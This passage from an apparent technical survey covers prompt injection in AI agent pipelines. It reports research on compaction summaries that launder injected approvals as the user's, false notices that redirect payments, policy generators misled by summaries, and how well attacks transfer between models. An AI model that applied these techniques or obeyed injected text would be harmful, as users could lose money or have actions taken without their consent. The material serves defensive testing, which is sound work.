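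*Compaction Laundering* does not explain why Pi's rate is 67–69% in one test and 100% in another. One possibility is that the lower figures combine runs with and without an imitated label. If three quarters of the runs had one, the expected average would be

0.75 × 87% + 0.25 × 6% ≈ 67%

This is a guess about the mix of runs, but it would explain most of the gap. The remaining difference, between 87% and 15 out of 15, could be due to chance with so few runs.

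The zeros for role-typed harnesses are harder to reconcile with Ye and colleagues' finding that changing role labels barely affected how a model classified a passage. The models and tasks differed, and a prompt that asks for the user's constraints may make the speaker's identity matter more. It would still be unwise to treat typed messages as guaranteed protection, especially since all 60 runs used the same planted text.

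The conversations were also staged, since Dabirsiaghi wrote them and called the summariser directly without running the complete products. In a real session, the agent might comment on a suspicious document before compaction, and the summariser would read that comment too. The staged conversations had no such comment, so laundering may be less frequent in practice. Dabirsiaghi works for a security company, which has an interest in the problem looking serious, though the code and data are public.

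Dabirsiaghi reported the flaw to the developers of all five flattening harnesses, and the proposed repair is a small change that escapes the labels. Products built on one of these harnesses inherit its way of passing on the history. Their owners can find out which kind they have by logging exactly what the summariser receives.

### Survival without laundering

Role-typed harnesses did not necessarily remove the planted text. In a separate test, Codex's summaries kept it in all nine runs but attributed it to a document. Some summaries from the role-typed harnesses also labelled it as a possible injection.

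Searching for a marker would produce the same result for Pi and Codex, even though the next agent would see a user's approval in one summary and a claim from a document in the other. Leong's follow-up runs suggest that this difference matters, because only plain instructions led to leaks.

Codex's protection depends on a few words that a later stage could drop. For example, an extractor filling in an "approvals" field from the summary might copy the approval but leave out the document it came from. The injected approval would then look genuine after the extraction stage instead of after the summary.

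Dabirsiaghi's experiment with Gemini CLI's prompt on flattened text gives a hint of this. Whether the summaries contained the planted text did not change through five compactions, but the number that noted its true origin varied between 2 and 5 out of 18.

### Repeated compaction, length and position

In Pi, injected text persisted when the model repeatedly summarised its own summaries. Dabirsiaghi ran 18 conversations through five compactions each. The planted text was present in 72% of the first summaries and 72% of the fifth, and the laundering rate stayed at 67%.

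If each compaction had independently kept the text with a probability of 72%, only

0.72⁵ ≈ 19%

of the conversations would still have contained it at the end. Instead, the first compaction settled the matter. Text that entered the first summary stayed, and text that the first summary left out did not return. Multiplying one survival rate by itself would therefore have badly underestimated the risk.

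Five compactions are few for a long job, however. Survival did change over time in the much longer run in *Delivery, Not Storage*, although the harness kept reinserting the facts. Testers whose agents run for days should still check later summaries as well as the first.

Conversation length and the position of the injected text made no visible difference to laundering in Pi. Dabirsiaghi tried seven lengths, from about 2,800 to 908,000 tokens, with three runs at each, and the summary presented the approval as the user's own every time. The result was the same when the text was near the start, in the middle or near the end of a conversation of about 130,000 tokens.

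With three runs at each setting, these tests could easily miss a moderate effect. The 21 runs at different lengths are more convincing together, but they don't rule out some decline.

Wang and colleagues found that both factors mattered for genuine constraints. On one set of agent sessions, the share of constraints kept reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the conversations grew. At 100,000 tokens, an open model using Pi's summarising prompt kept 36%. Dabirsiaghi used stronger models and planted text about the job in progress, and either might explain the difference. The obvious way to find out would be to run genuine constraints and planted text through the same conversations, but no one has done this.

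### False approvals without an attacker

Summaries sometimes contain approvals that nobody gave, even without an injection. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) checked handoff summaries, which an agent writes for its own later use, against a record of what each task permitted. With two small open models, between 0.1% and 1.3% of summaries contained an unsupported approval, and between 1.2% and 2.4% an unsupported restriction. The true rates may be higher, because the reviewers read only summaries that a simple program had flagged.

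Chu traced 42 of the false approvals to their sources. In 18 cases, someone had given approval and later withdrawn it. In another 21, the approval was a remark by someone with no authority to give it. A summariser can therefore turn a bystander's comment into permission even when the comment doesn't imitate a label.

The wording of the system prompt also mattered. It originally included a vague sentence saying that some actions need approval. When Chu replaced that sentence with one explaining where requirements come from, the share of summaries containing unsupported restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks.

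These errors are rare compared with laundering in flattening harnesses, but a company that produces thousands of summaries a day will see them regularly. A false approval in one summary therefore does not prove that an attack occurred.

The agent that reads the summary may be unable to help find the cause. Woolford and Suzuki took a coding session in which an agent had worked out how to do its task, and had Pi summarise it 35 times. In 26 of the summaries, Pi's summariser stated flatly that the approach was impossible. The agent had settled the question in its private reasoning, which Pi does not show to the summariser. Some agents that continued from these summaries described the false claim as something they had confirmed themselves.

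This was a single session with one small model, and the researchers were comparing Pi with their own compaction tool. The result is still a good reason not to rely on an agent's account of where an instruction came from. The tester should compare the summary with the original messages, so the harness has to keep them.

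## Telling injected data from genuine data in a summary

Comparing a summary with the original messages shows where a claim came from, but not whether it is true. Suppose a tenant asks an agent to read a notice that appears to be from the landlord, but a fraudster wrote it and gave their own bank account for the rent. A summary that says "the notice gives this account" is accurate and names the right source, but the account belongs to the fraudster.

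The account number is injected data, which is false information that a model takes in as part of its ordinary task. An injected instruction is addressed to the model and meant to give it a different task. An agent that pays the fraudster because of an injected instruction has abandoned the user's request, while one that pays because of injected data is still carrying out the request, with the wrong account number. Some researchers class injected data as a form of indirect prompt injection, even though the model never treats it as an instruction.

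### How much the difference matters

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared injected instructions with injected data on an agent running GPT-5.2. The data attacks disguised an attacker's text as details that a trusted tool had supplied, such as the sender of an email. With no defence beyond the model's own training, the instruction attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time and the data attacks 49.1%. A program that screens incoming text for injections caught 326 of the 935 instruction attacks and none of the 108 data attacks. The instructions came from a benchmark published in 2024, so developers have had time to train against attacks like them, which may exaggerate the gap.

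Injected data also appears outside the laboratory. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,682 real CVs for text hidden from human readers. About 1% contained hidden injections, and more than 90% of those injections were only data, such as lists of skills. Some of this text was probably aimed at older keyword-matching software, since part of the collection goes back more than six years.

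An extraction experiment gives weaker support. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five models fill in industrial documents such as safety data sheets. The most resistant, a Claude Sonnet model, followed none of the injections that told it to override its task, but attempts to falsify a detail succeeded in 45% of trials. For GPT-4o, the success rates were 30% and 100%, respectively. However, the falsifying injections were partly instructions, because they told the model that a detail was wrong and needed changing. The result may show only that models often fail to refuse requests that resemble ordinary editing.

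### A program that takes the summary for the user

An agent that can pay bills needs limits on whom it may pay. *Progent* (2025) describes a way to set such limits automatically. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy listing the tool calls the agent may make, and ordinary software blocks every other call. If the user asks for a particular email, the initial policy allows only a search for that sender and subject. An injection may still lead the agent to try to send an email, but the software will block it.

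This works only if the text that the program reads as the request came from the user. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, found that compaction breaks this condition. In all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded in Claude Code and Codex, the harness put the summary into the conversation as a user message. Progent looks for the request in the latest user message, so it can mistake the summary for the user's request.

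In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and one of the transactions contains an injected instruction to send money to the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. The compaction summary then lists the blocked payment as unfinished work, and the next policy allows exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account.

The position of the summary matters as well as its contents. In one test on banking tasks, the policy listed the attacker's account in 16 of 30 cases when the summary was a user message, and in none of 28 cases when the same summary was a tool result.

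Fei and colleagues had to change Progent to run these tests. Its own integrations write one policy at the start of a session, and no later summary can replace it. But an agent with such a policy completed the user's second task in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 when it got a new policy for each request. The results below are therefore for the version with a new policy for each request, not the one Progent's developers ship.

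### When the summary drops the account number

Fei and colleagues distinguish between a policy that contains the attacker's account number and one that would allow the attacker's payment. A policy that sets no limit on the recipient would allow the payment without naming anyone.

If the summary has dropped the account number, the model that writes the policy can name it only by guessing. The retention bound limits how often a guess can succeed. For an identifier x and a policy of at most ℓ characters,

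P(policy names x) ≤ ℓ² × 2^(−h)

Here h is the min-entropy of the identifier in bits, which measures how unpredictable the identifier is to someone who has read the summary. The identifier's most likely value has a probability of 2^(−h) for that reader. The proof is that a policy of ℓ characters contains at most ℓ² different stretches of text, and each has at most a 2^(−h) chance of being the identifier.

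A random 12-digit account number has a min-entropy of just under 40 bits. With h = 40 and a policy of 2,000 characters, the bound is

2,000² × 2^(−40) ≈ 0.0000036

or about 4 in a million.

The experimental results are consistent with the proof. Of 1,472 summaries, 918 had dropped the attacker's identifier, and none of the 918 policies written from those summaries contained it. The proof doesn't strictly apply to the benchmark's identifiers, because they were fixed and public, but the models still didn't guess them.

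The bound offers little protection when the identifier is easy to find elsewhere. In a separate benchmark, the attacker registered a malicious tool, and its name appeared in the list of tools that the policy-writing model always reads. That model allowed the tool in 56 of 129 cases where the summary kept its name, and in 4 of 63 where the summary dropped it.

The bound also doesn't limit how often a policy allows the payment. Of 410 banking policies written from summaries without the attacker's account, 78 would still have allowed it. Fei and colleagues then ran agents under 80 policies of this kind, from banking and office tasks. In 26 runs, the agent carried out the attacker's action, each time after going back to the poisoned record for the missing identifier. A tester who doesn't find the account number in the summary therefore can't conclude that the payment is impossible.

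### When a forged record looks genuine

If the summary keeps the account number, something has to decide whether to trust it. Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any system that has only the text to go on, with no separate record of who wrote which part:

P(accepts a genuine record) − P(accepts a forged one) ≤ TV(genuine, forged)

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Here, one distribution describes everything the system might read when the record is genuine, and the other describes what it might read when an attacker wrote it.

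The limit follows almost directly from the definition. The system's decision depends only on the text and perhaps some random choices, so its chance of accepting cannot change by more than the text does.

If the distance is 0.1, a system that accepts 95% of genuine records must also accept at least 85% of forged ones. A better prompt or a more capable model would not lower that minimum, because the system would still be working from the same text.

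Even this can be optimistic. In a made-up example, 30% of genuine notices and 20% of forged ones mention the tenant's flat number, and the notices are otherwise alike. The distance is 0.1. A rule that accepts only notices with a flat number achieves the full difference of 10 percentage points in acceptance rates, but it rejects 70% of genuine notices. The best rule that accepts 95% of genuine notices also accepts about 94% of forged ones.

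If forged notices follow exactly the same pattern as genuine ones, the distance between them is zero, and the system must accept both equally often. It could still be safe if it refused both and asked the user, but this would delay every genuine change of account.

An injected instruction gives a system much stronger evidence of tampering than injected data does, because a genuine notice from a landlord has no reason to address a language model. The theorem therefore plausibly explains why models notice injected instructions and miss injected data. But Fei and colleagues do not estimate the distance for real notices, so the theorem doesn't predict how many forgeries a particular system will accept.

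### What a warning changes

A summary can keep an account number and also contain a warning about it. Fei and colleagues examined 766 summaries that kept the attacker's identifier, all written with compaction prompts from real products. They counted a summary as containing a warning if it used any of a short list of expressions, such as "suspicious" or "untrusted". The policy named the identifier in 7 of the 230 cases with a warning (3%) and in 349 of the 536 without one (65%).

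Summaries with warnings may differ from those without in other ways, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which they added one sentence to each of 150 summaries, flagging the identifier as a possible injection. Naming fell from 61% to 39%, and no policy changed in the opposite direction.

Warnings therefore have an effect, though a smaller one than the raw comparison suggests. One likely reason is that the rest of each summary stayed the same and could still present the payment as something to finish. When a model writes its own warning, it has probably also described the rest of the episode differently.

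Wording also matters. Some summaries described the payment as blocked, declined or refused. The policy still named the account in 58 of 137 such cases (42%) when the summary contained none of the warning expressions, but in none of 65 when it contained one. Recording that a payment failed is evidently a poor substitute for recording that the request was suspicious, as the March spending example also shows.

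The user's own task had a weaker influence. On banking tasks, the policy named the attacker's account in 47 of 95 cases where the task had its own payee, and in 44 of 58 where it did not.

### Newer models warn about instructions but rarely about data

Most of the results so far come from summaries by gpt-4o-mini, a 2024 model. Fei and colleagues repeated the banking tests with two models from spring 2026, gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-5.5. They used both the benchmark's injected instructions and a false notice that contained an account number but no instruction. The user had asked the agent to act on the notice.

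| Summariser | Injected text | Summary kept the account | Kept it with a warning | Policy named the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | Instruction | 26 of 40 | 0 | 11 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | Instruction | 39 of 40 | 39 | 1 |
| gpt-5.5 | Instruction | 40 of 40 | 40 | 0 |
| gpt-4o-mini | False notice | 9 of 16 | 0 | 7 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | False notice | 16 of 16 | 0 | 9 |
| gpt-5.5 | False notice | 16 of 16 | 3 | 9 |

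The newer models kept the attacker's account more often than the old one did. They were safer against injected instructions because they warned about them, which they did in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's identifier across three sets of tasks. They were no safer against the false notice. The policy named the attacker's account in 7 of 16 cases with the old summariser and in 9 of 16 with each new one. There are too few cases for this small rise to be meaningful, but they show no sign of improvement.

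Injected data had little effect when the user's request did not require it. In tests of two other kinds of data on the newer models, the summaries rarely contained a warning, yet the policy named the account in only 5 of the 54 cases where the summary had kept the account.

The false notice also produced the one large error in a statistical model that Fei and colleagues built to predict how often a policy would name the attacker. They fixed the model's settings in advance and tested it on summaries by gpt-5.6-luna, which it had not been fitted to. Its predictions were within 10 percentage points of the observed rate in 8 of 9 comparisons. The exception was the false notice, where it predicted 52% and the policy named the attacker in all 11 cases.

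These tests have a weakness. If a user asks an agent to act on a notice, a policy that allows payment to the account in the notice arguably does what the user wanted. Fei and colleagues therefore ran a clearer test. The user gave the agent the landlord's correct account and asked what a notice said, and the notice contained a different account. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay this month's rent.

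| | False account as data | False account in an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that kept the account and warned about it | 30 of 319 | 159 of 159 |
| Policies by gpt-4o that admitted the false account | 290 of 320 (91%) | 0 of 160 |
| Policies by gpt-5.5 that admitted the false account | 189 of 320 (59%) | 0 of 160 |

When the same models wrote the policy from the user's messages, without the summary, none of the policies for this request allowed the false account. The summary contained both accounts, and a model writing the policy from it could not reliably tell which one the user had chosen.

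This failure was avoidable despite the text-only bound. Before compaction, the conversation recorded which account the user had supplied and which a tool had returned, so nobody had to judge whether the notice was genuine. Compaction removed that record. Fei and colleagues propose restoring it with a gate that gives the policy-writing model only the user's authenticated messages.

The 91% and 59% are shares of policies, not of payments. When Fei and colleagues had gpt-5.4-mini act under policies written from summaries, it paid the false account in 33 of 80 runs. The 320 cases also overlap heavily, because they use the same 40 episodes with every combination of two compaction prompts, two summarisers and two versions of the notice.

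Compaction makes the problem much worse, but it isn't the only cause. Progent can also update its policy during a task, based on what tools return. In the same sessions, before any compaction, these updates added a payment to the false account in 8 of 80 cases with injected data and in none of the 40 with injected instructions.

### Does the model or the harness decide?

Two studies in earlier sections appear to disagree about why injected text survives a summary, but they tested different kinds of text and measured different outcomes. Wang tested a relay between two agents and concluded that survival depends on the model writing the summary. *Compaction Laundering* compared nine coding harnesses and attributed survival to the code that prepares the conversation for the summariser.

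| | Model explanation | Harness explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Wang | *Compaction Laundering* |
| Injected text | An open command containing a marker | A statement that looked like the user's approval |
| Outcome | Whether the marker reached shared memory and then an outgoing action | Whether the summary presented the approval as the user's own |
| Main comparison | Five models in one harness | Nine harnesses, each with the same three models |

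Genuine text on an ordinary web page almost never includes an open command, so a model can recognise an injected one from the text alone. Some models left the command out of their summaries, and others copied it. Wang attributes Claude's success to how it behaves when it writes to memory, not to its overall capability.

Users often give real approvals, and once a harness has flattened the conversation into plain text, a false approval looks nearly the same as a real one. The text-only bound then applies to every model, however capable, which may be why Pi's laundering rate was so similar for models from three laboratories.

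It may also explain why a rule against injections helped little. In *Compaction Laundering*, restoring the rule to Gemini CLI's prompt on a flattened history lowered the laundering rate by 7 percentage points for Anthropic's model, 21 for OpenAI's and 26 for Zhipu's, but the rate stayed at 46% or higher for all three.

In a harness that sends typed messages, the role field can show that an approval came from a tool and not from the user. But it can't show that an account number in a notice is false, because a genuine notice would come through the same tool with the same role. The zeros for role-typed harnesses are therefore weak evidence about injected data.

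The results of Fei and colleagues also show that neither explanation is complete, even for instructions. They ran gpt-4o-mini with eight compaction prompts that ship with Claude Code, and the summary kept the attacker's account in 4 to 34 of 40 banking episodes, depending on the prompt. The harness can therefore affect survival as well as attribution. The model can affect attribution too, since the newer summarisers flagged injected instructions that gpt-4o-mini had recorded without comment.

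A harness can also lose attribution after it has written the summary. Fei and colleagues found that Codex, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, none of which laundered the false approval, can put the summary back into the conversation as a user message. The summary may correctly attribute an approval to a document, but a program that checks only the message's role will treat all of it as the user's words.

Their live tests of Claude Code suggest a limit to Wang's finding that Claude removes injections when it summarises. With Claude Opus 5.5 writing the summaries, the payment account named in an injected instruction survived in 19 of 20 sessions. The summaries described it as part of an instruction that the agent had declined, and the policies left it out. In a smaller test that gave the account only as data, every summary that kept it presented it plainly as the account for the rent, and in 4 of 5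 sessions the policy would have allowed the agent to redirect the rent. The comparison with Wang's results is loose because the models, harnesses and tasks all differed, but it suggests that Claude removed the injections in the relay partly because they were open commands.

A team that tests its summariser only with injected commands may therefore choose a good model and still not know how the pipeline handles a false invoice. To find out, the team also needs to test documents in which an ordinary fact is wrong and check what the last stage does with that fact.

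## Testing on several models: how well injections transfer

A team's pipeline tests cover particular models and particular injections, so the results may no longer apply if the provider retires one of those models or the team switches to a cheaper extractor. The team can check this by running the same attacks on several models and recording the results in a transfer matrix.

### Reading a transfer matrix

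Each row of the matrix contains attacks that first succeeded on one model, the source. Each column is a model on which the tester runs those attacks again, the target. The number in a cell is

T(A → B) = (attacks from A that succeed on B) / (attacks from A rerun on B)

Here is a made-up example with a resistant model A and a weaker model B.

| Attacks that first beat | Rerun on A | Rerun on B |
|---|---|---|
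| A | 60% | 80% |
| B | 4% | 70% |

In row A, attacks found on A succeed against B 80% of the time. In column A, attacks found on A often work against A itself, but nearly all of those found on B fail. The diagonal (60% and 70%) shows how often attacks work again on the model they were found on. These rates are below 100% because a model can respond differently to the same input.

T(A → B) estimates how likely model B is to obey the attacker's original text, given that model A obeyed it. It doesn't measure whether an injection survives a pipeline with A as the extractor and B as the final agent, because there B receives only what A wrote after reading that text. In Wang's relay tests, GPT-4o-mini acted on injected text far more often when DeepSeek had summarised it than when GPT-4o-mini had. A low number in the matrix therefore doesn't mean that two models are safe to use in sequence.

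### A competition's attacks rerun on 15 models

The competition run by the security firm Gray Swan produced 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Dziemian and colleagues selected up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and tested them on the same 13 models and two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that does not reason before answering. They left out the scenarios with screenshots for four models that cannot process images.

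| Attacks that first beat | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | More than 10% on every one |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

The Opus row covers only 44 attacks, so its percentages are imprecise. The 95% Wilson interval for a rate of 44% in 44 runs is roughly 30% to 59%.

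Column totals varied just as widely. Across all sources, 53% of attacks succeeded on Qwen3 VL, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. These totals include each competition model's own attacks. For Opus 4.5, 2.5% is about 67 successes, at least 22 of which came from its own 44 attacks, so attacks from other models succeeded at most about 1.7% of the time.

Gemini 3 Pro had an advantage over Gemini 2.5 Pro because nobody attacked it in the competition, so its column contains no attacks developed on it. This can't explain the whole gap. At most 369 attacks (nine in each of 41 scenarios) were developed on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of them had worked again, the rest would still have succeeded against it about 36% of the time.

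All these figures are much higher than the competition's own success rates because every attack in the sample had already succeeded once. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of competition attempts and 2.5% of reruns. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on another Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try and 63% of the time within 100 tries.

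### Why attacks transfer better in one direction

Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 usually worked on weaker models too, but the reverse was rare. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to overcome good safety training exploits a more fundamental weakness, which other models share. That may be true, but some asymmetry would appear even if the models shared no weaknesses.

In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) had agents do everyday tasks, such as checking a calendar, on copies of six popular websites. They combined 18 tasks with 35 injections each and ran all 630 combinations on each of six models. An attack counted as successful if the agent clicked an element that led to the attacker's site.

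GPT-5 clicked in 80 cases (13%) and DeepSeek-R1 in 273 (43%). The published percentages imply that 71 attacks beat both models, so

T(GPT-5 → DeepSeek-R1) = 71/80 ≈ 89%

T(DeepSeek-R1 → GPT-5) = 71/273 = 26%

The same 71 attacks are in both numerators, and only the denominators differ. Whenever two models face one common set of attacks, the ratio between the two cells is fixed by the models' overall success rates:

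T(A → B) / T(B → A) = P(attack beats B) / P(attack beats A)

If the two models' weaknesses had been unrelated, attacks that beat GPT-5 would still have beaten DeepSeek-R1 43% of the time, while attacks that beat DeepSeek-R1 would have beaten GPT-5 only 13% of the time. The better evidence of a shared weakness is therefore how far a transfer rate exceeds the target's usual rate. Attacks that beat GPT-5 succeeded on the other five models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with about 28% if weaknesses were unrelated. For attacks that beat DeepSeek-R1, the average was 39.1%, compared with an expected 21%. These models' weaknesses therefore overlap a great deal, in both directions.

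Of the 80 attacks that succeeded against GPT-5, 77 used the same one of two kinds of clickable element, so the models may have responded more to that element than to the wording around it.

Korgul and colleagues conclude that attacks found on more robust models transfer better. Their results for Llama 4 Maverick suggest that attacks transfer well if they succeed against a model that few attacks work on, whatever the reason for its resistance. Only 17% of attacks succeeded against Llama, but it also completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks when there was no attack, so its resistance may be mostly due to incompetence. The attacks that succeeded against it still transferred at an average rate of 70%, slightly higher than the rate for those that succeeded against Claude Sonnet 3.7, a far more capable agent.

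The formula does not apply exactly to the Gray Swan matrix, where each row contains different attacks, but the same kind of selection affects the results. Differences between the competition's scenarios probably strengthen it. Attackers beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, but beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. If those 13 scenarios were easy for attackers, weaker models would have done badly there against almost any attack. Comparing rows within the same scenarios would show how much of the transfer is due to the attacks themselves.

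Participants could also develop an attack on one model and then try it on another. If they refined an attack on weak models before trying it on Opus, it would naturally work on weak models too. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, which evened out the attention each model received but did not prevent participants from reusing attacks. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this reuse may have inflated transfer.

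Attacks found on a weak model are a poor test of a strong one. The attacks found on Qwen had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.5, so the model would look very secure to a team that had only those attacks, even though 44 others in the same dataset had succeeded against it.

### Attacks that fail on their own source

Many of the competition's successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the model each had originally worked against. The team had tried each attack once per model, so some attacks were in the sample only because they had succeeded by chance.

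How much luck mattered can be estimated. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it also enters the sample with probability p, so the expected success rate on a rerun is

E[p²] / E[p]

where E is the average over all attempts. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had had the same 0.5% chance, only about 0.5% of the collected attacks would have worked again. At least half did. The chances must therefore have varied enormously, with most attempts almost hopeless and a few quite reliable.

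When a pipeline has an attack success rate of 0.5%, an attacker with one of the reliable attacks might therefore need one or two tries, while everyone else might never succeed. The rate does not mean that an attacker needs about 200 tries whatever they send.

If an attack developed on model A works on model B 40% of the time, B may resist it, or the attack may be unreliable on every model. A tester can distinguish these cases by running each attack several times on both models and reporting the matrix's diagonal, which shows how often each attack works on the model it was developed on, next to the other results.

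### An email assistant and later models

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports on a larger competition that more closely resembled the summarising pipelines described earlier. Its 839 participants sent emails to a simulated assistant. In half of the difficulty levels, the user had asked the assistant to summarise recent emails. An attack succeeded if the assistant sent an unauthorised email with the right recipient and content, and no active detector caught the attack.

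The assistant ran on Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini, both 2024 models. Afterwards, the organisers replayed the attacks, unchanged, on models that participants had never attacked.

| Target | Replayed attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 32% |
| GPT-5, with high reasoning effort | 23% |

Meta trained SecAlign specifically to resist prompt injection, and fewer than 5% of attacks on older benchmarks succeed against it. On other benchmarks for agents, at most 0.2% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5. Abdelnabi and colleagues attribute the low rates to the older benchmarks' reliance on a small number of fixed templates, whereas many of the emails in their competition read like ordinary office mail.

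They also tested transfer between tasks by putting the emails in a data file and asking a coding agent running GPT-4o to analyse it. The attacks succeeded 37% of the time, down from 58% with the email assistant. The coding agent could still send email, so the attackers' goal was still possible. When a model rewrote the attacks for agents with other tools, 28% led the agent to upload a file and 45% to delete calendar entries. An attack can therefore work on models and applications other than those it was written for, although it succeeds less often.

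The 23% for GPT-5 seems to conflict with the Gray Swan matrix, in which attacks from weak models did badly on strong ones. One likely reason is the attacker's goal. In three of the four levels of *LLMail-Inject*, the assistant only had to send a single harmless word to a particular address. The Gray Swan scenarios required the agent to act clearly against the user's interests and usually to hide it. A model may therefore follow the harmless instruction even if it would refuse the harmful ones.

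All three studies found that injections often work on models other than the one they first succeeded against, and that the success rate depends heavily on the target model. Their percentages are not comparable because the studies measured different things.

| | Dziemian and colleagues | Korgul and colleagues | Abdelnabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the attacks | Competitors, against 13 models | The researchers, as one set for all models | Competitors, against two models |
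| What counts as success | A harmful action, usually concealed from the user | One click | Sending an unauthorised email |
| How they measured transfer | Reran attacks that had succeeded | Compared results on the same 630 cases | Replayed old attacks on new models |
| Results separated by source model | Yes | Yes | No |

### Are injections specific to one model?

Many injections written for one model fail on another. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL but on none of the commercial models. They also found that the most successful techniques differed between Claude, GPT and open models, though one technique was near the top for all three groups. Korgul and colleagues similarly found that the most effective social appeals varied by model. The researchers who attacked Clio wrote a separate payload for each model family.

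But some injections work widely. Dziemian and colleagues used an embedding model to group near-identical attacks in their sample into families, linking those with very similar meanings. The largest family had 63 attacks, all from one participant, and had succeeded on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. One person can therefore threaten products from several companies without starting again for each.

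The search found only five families that covered at least three scenarios, containing 117 attacks in total, about 4% of the sample. This underestimates how much the attacks have in common, since two that express the same idea in different words could fall below the similarity threshold. Attacks in the same family differ slightly, so the result doesn't show that one fixed text succeeded against nine models. It also doesn't show how often a family's attacks failed, because the sample contains only successes.

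For a security assessment, the average matters less than these exceptions. If 96% of attacks fail after the model is changed, the pipeline may still be exposed to the other 4%, and anyone who finds one can reuse it. Switching models should not count as a defence until someone has rerun the attacks.

### Results for models from late 2026

Newer models have replaced nearly all of those above. The most detailed recent results are in Anthropic's September 2026 system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Fable 5.1.

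An updated version of the Gray Swan benchmark contains 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan chose because they transferred well. Against Fable 5.1, 0.1% of attacks succeeded on one try and 1.0% within 15. The 15-try rate was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5, 6.5% for Fable 5 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another company. For most of the other models, it was between 24% and 53%.

Anthropic reports results only for models that competitors had not attacked in the contests that supplied the benchmark, because attacks are often tailored to the models in a contest, which then do worse. The comparison therefore measures only how well attacks transfer to models they were not developed against. This makes it fairer between models, but it gives little idea of how well Fable 5.1 would resist people who attack it directly.

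Changes to the benchmark also affect the reported rates. The 2.0% reported for Opus 5 when it came out in July appears to come from an earlier edition. The new edition adds nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the same model's rate on it is more than twice as high. A team that compares two system cards should first check whether they used the same attacks.

The card also reports results for attackers that had more chance to prepare. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on newer ones. Gray Swan later built a stronger version with longer training and more varied attacks. In a separate browser test, Anthropic reused attacks first found on Claude Opus 4.7. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before answering and lacked Anthropic's extra protection against injections.

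| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 9.3 | 9.7 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.9 | 86.9 | 90.9 | 19.5 |
| Browser, attacks found on Opus 4.7 | 2.6 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

On the same 40 scenarios, Opus 5 did better than both Fable models against the original attacker but worse than both against the stronger one, so a ranking of models can reverse when the attacks change. Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive because the attacker practised on the scenarios used to score it and had 200 attempts at each.

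The model names at the top of the columns are also misleading. When one of Anthropic's filters flags a request as related to hacking or biology, an older model answers instead, usually Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the original attacker, 95% of the valid responses to requests sent to Fable 5.1 came from Opus 4.8. Every successful attack in Fable 5.1's two coding tests was on the older model, although Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests in the first test and 2,826 in the second.

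Those zeros are encouraging, but they don't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled the whole set, because the filter decided which requests the model answered and may have diverted the most dangerous ones. Logging which model produced each response helps pipeline testers avoid attributing results to the wrong model in a transfer matrix, an error that makes the matrix worse than having none.

Anthropic's extra protections lowered the stronger attacker's success rate on Fable 5.1 from 56.9% to 12.8%. In the browser test, its strongest set of protections stopped every attack on Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Even these results are slightly out of date, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

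### Little evidence about summarisers

Almost all of these tests measured whether an agent took an action. *LLMail-Inject* is closest to a summarising pipeline because its assistant often had to summarise emails, but it scored only whether the assistant sent an email, not whether the payload survived in the summary.

Wang's relay tests and *Compaction Laundering* compared how different models pass text on, but neither records whether the same injections got through different models' summaries.

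A team could measure transfer with two matrices for each stage, one for whether the model obeyed the injection and one for whether its output still contained the payload. The two could look very different. In Fei and colleagues' tests with injected banking instructions, gpt-5.5 always kept the attacker's account number but flagged it with a warning, so every entry in its column would be 0% in the first matrix and 100% in the second.

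## Explaining why an injection works on one model and fails on another

A transfer matrix can show that an injection failed on a second model, but not why it failed. The reason affects how long the protection will last. If the injection failed because it was written for the first model's input format, an attacker can rewrite it for the second. If the second model has learned to recognise that kind of attack, the attacker probably has more work to do.

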